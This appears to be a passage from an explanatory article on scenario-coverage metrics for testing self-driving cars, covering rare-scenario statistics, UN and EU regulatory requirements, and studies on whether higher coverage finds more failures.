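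The weights are uncertain too, since they come from a limited amount of driving. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares how often features such as weather and road type occur in a set of tests and in real operation, and gives the agreement as an interval instead of a single number. A simple way to get such intervals is to add two imaginary trips to the data. If one of ten recorded trips was rainy, the share of rainy trips ranges from 1/12 (8%) if both imaginary trips were dry to 3/12 (25%) if both were rainy. With 100 rainy trips out of 1,000, the interval shrinks to between 10.0% and 10.2%.

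### Rare scenarios on the road

Researchers who collect driving scenarios also want to know when they have found all the categories. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats this as a *coupon collector's problem*, the problem of working out how many packets someone has to buy to own every picture in a series. It calculates how large a dataset must be to contain every category above a given frequency, with a chosen level of confidence.

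The number of random scenarios needed depends largely on the threshold, which is the frequency of the rarest category the test is meant to include. If a category makes up one scenario in 1,000, about 3,000 random scenarios are enough to include it with 95% confidence. But there could be up to 1,000 categories of that size, and including all of them with the same confidence takes about 9,900 scenarios. With a threshold of one in a million, including them all takes about 17 million. The 95% confidence does not apply to categories rarer than the threshold.

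These rare categories may account for much of the danger. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) considers the common method of repeatedly finding events that cause unsafe behaviour and fixing the software. If the events have a *heavy tail*, meaning that a great many rare ones together make up a large part of the risk, finding enough of them may be too expensive.

Suppose one car has a single hazard that occurs once in 1,000 hours, and another has 10,000 different hazards that each occur once in ten million hours. Both cars meet a hazard once in 1,000 hours on average. Engineers can make the first car safe by fixing that one hazard. Driving the second car for 10,000 hours reveals about ten hazards, and fixing those ten lowers the risk by only 0.1%.

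A Good–Turing estimate can distinguish the two cars if we count encounters with hazards instead of runs. The first car meets the same hazard about ten times, so the estimated share of future encounters that will involve unknown hazards is zero. The second car's ten hazards are probably all different, so its estimate is 100%. Engineers who keep finding new kinds of failure therefore have evidence that many others remain, even if they have fixed every one they found.

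### What regulators ask for

The UN's new rules for automated driving require manufacturers to include coverage in the case they present. A UN forum on vehicle standards approved the rules in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They consist of two texts under separate international agreements. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes one of them, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, for Canadian manufacturers.

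The other text, provisionally numbered UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the countries in its vehicle standards agreement of the text. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main passages. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading. The quoted passages require manufacturers to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". ODD stands for *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the vehicle is supposed to work. Assessors check whether the combined coverage of simulation, test-track and road tests is enough to support the manufacturer's claims. The evidence must also provide "reasonable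 coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events", including conditions at and beyond the limits of the domain.

None of the quoted passages sets a percentage or defines the classes. Manufacturers choose the measure and the target, and assessors judge whether the choice is reasonable. Foretellix also writes that miles driven do not count as evidence under the regulation, but the passages it quotes don't fully support this claim. The regulation requires three kinds of testing, including road tests.

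The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an April proposal for guidance on the rules, lists four things to consider when judging coverage: the operating environment, the vehicle's driving skills, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules. A footnote adds that none is enough alone. Another proposal from the same day, also called *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), asks manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they chose, but removes references to statistical methods for deciding how many are enough. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), further revision was planned before a meeting in September.

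In the European Union, the original text of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows authorities to assess tests by "setting minimum coverage thresholds for various metrics", but gives no threshold. Authorities must also check that the manufacturer's plans are robust, for example that they include "reasonable coverage of chosen scenarios testing by the validation tool chosen". This wording concerns how well a tool such as a simulator handles the scenarios on the list, not how well the list represents the road. A separate passage requires manufacturers to add scenarios to the list for reasonably foreseeable critical situations. The values in these scenarios "shouldn't be limited to values already observed in documented data bases".

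Besides coverage, the EU's standard requires the manufacturer to show that the vehicle doesn't increase risk compared with human drivers, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour comes from a footnote to this regulation, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. The approval applies to particular equipment. Manufacturers must report sensor changes for further assessment, and an identification number records the relevant software.

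In some of the EU's scenarios, the standard for passing depends on what the vehicle can detect. In towns and on rural roads, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in full view at up to five kilometres per hour. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle only has to slow by at least 20 kilometres per hour before impact. The lower standard makes sense because the vehicle may get the same readings as on an empty street until the pedestrian comes into view.

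The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment took effect on 24 March, added requirements for automated parking and removed limits on the number of vehicles that can be approved.

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) help manufacturers produce the evidence. ISO 34502 describes how to identify risk factors, derive critical scenarios from them and use the scenarios to judge whether a driving system is free of unreasonable risk. ISO 34505 explains how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases. Unlike the UN and EU regulations, ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

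All these rules rely on scenarios that someone has collected or invented. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) note that testers often take these scenarios from driving data. Their paper, *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, proposes ways to measure whether the collected scenarios cover the relevant parts of the operating domain.

### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

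If coverage were a good predictor of how many failures a test set finds, sets with higher coverage would find more than other sets of the same size. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) compared two ways of choosing tests in the driving simulator CARLA. A car with one camera had to avoid another car at a T-junction. Each test used one of 12 combinations of routes and set eight conditions, such as fog and road friction, to one of six levels each. One method chose situations at random, and the other favoured routes and levels that had occurred least often.

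Tahir and Alexander then planted three faults in the car's software, one at a time, and ran 100 tests with each method:

| Fault | Collisions, random tests | Collisions, coverage-guided tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Car requires 95% certainty before it recognises a vehicle | 69 | 58 |
| Car reacts only to vehicles in the exact centre of its view | 54 | 51 |
| Car reacts only to extremely close vehicles | 40 | 37 |

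Random tests found slightly more failures for every fault, but differences of this size could be due to chance. Coverage didn't help here, perhaps because each fault caused collisions in many different situations, so almost any set of tests would have exposed it.

The coverage-guided tests were spread more evenly over the 12 routes than the random tests. With random tests, some routes had a failure rate of 100%, partly because the car had driven them so few times. Tahir and Alexander consider the rates from coverage-guided tests more reliable for finding the car's weaknesses. But 100 tests allow only about eight per route, so a measured failure rate of 50% has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. The tests also covered very few combinations of route and conditions. Twelve routes and eight conditions with six levels each make about 20 million combinations, so 100 tests can include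 every route and every level while trying only one combination in 200,000.

Neelofar and Aleti (2024), in *Towards Reliable AI*, calculated how several measures of a set of tests correlate with the number of tests that fail. They used two existing collections of simulated driving tests, one with 28,964 tests and one with 5,639, and drew 30 samples of 2,500 tests each. Their own coverage measure is the share of the possible area that the tests occupy on a two-dimensional map. Its correlation with failures was moderate and not statistically significant. Shannon's index, a common measure of variety, correlated positively with failures in one collection and negatively in the other. Two other measures of variety had no significant correlation with failures in either collection.

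Only one measure, the area of the map in which failing tests outnumber successful ones, had a strong and significant correlation in both collections. Testers can calculate this area only after they know which tests failed, so it can't help them decide whether a new set of tests is likely to find failures. Neelofar and Aleti's sampling also favours this measure, because they set the share of failing tests in advance, between 5% and 75%, and adding failing tests enlarges the area where they outnumber successful ones.

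Neelofar and Aleti also cite earlier studies of neural networks that found no significant correlation between coverage and faults. Those studies measured coverage inside the network, for example by how many of its units the tests activate.

Other results described earlier are just as mixed. PhysCov's coverage rose with the number of crashes found, but the search that found the most failures in the surgical robot covered the fewest cells. There is no good evidence that higher coverage generally predicts more failures.

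### Coverage as a way to find gaps

A low coverage figure can still be useful, because engineers can use the untested classes to choose their next tests. For example, a robot may hit every wheelchair it meets, but random runs may never include one. If wheelchairs are on the list of classes, a tester will notice that none has appeared and can stage a single test, which exposes the fault. Engineers can then fix it before anyone gets hurt, though the test doesn't measure how often the robot will fail in use.

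*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* shows how to find such gaps. It defines each class by which features occur in a segment of driving. For example, four features (oncoming traffic, a crossing pedestrian, following another vehicle and overtaking) give 2⁴ = 16 possible classes. Comparing these with the recorded classes might reveal that no pedestrian has crossed while the car was overtaking. The simulated drives covered more than 90% of the relevant classes in a set involving pedestrians.

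The map by Neelofar and Aleti has a similar use. They draw a boundary around the tests that should be possible, leaving out unlikely combinations of features. For an existing set of driving tests, large areas inside the boundary were empty. They recommend adding tests there, especially close to areas where many tests have failed.

A gap may exist because the combination is impossible, because it is possible but very rare, or because the testers overlooked it. Engineers have to decide which applies, and then run a test, remove the class from the list or keep the robot away from such places. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* also describes coverage as a way to decide when to stop testing. That works for planning, since a team has to end a round of tests at some point, but reaching the target doesn't establish how often the vehicle will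 fail.

A list of classes also cannot show which ones its writers failed to think of, so it helps to have someone else look for missing classes. A proposed addition to the UN guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would let authorities name situations missing from a manufacturer's evidence and ask for further tests. They could also vary the starting conditions of tests the vehicle has already passed, including at or beyond the limits of its operating domain.
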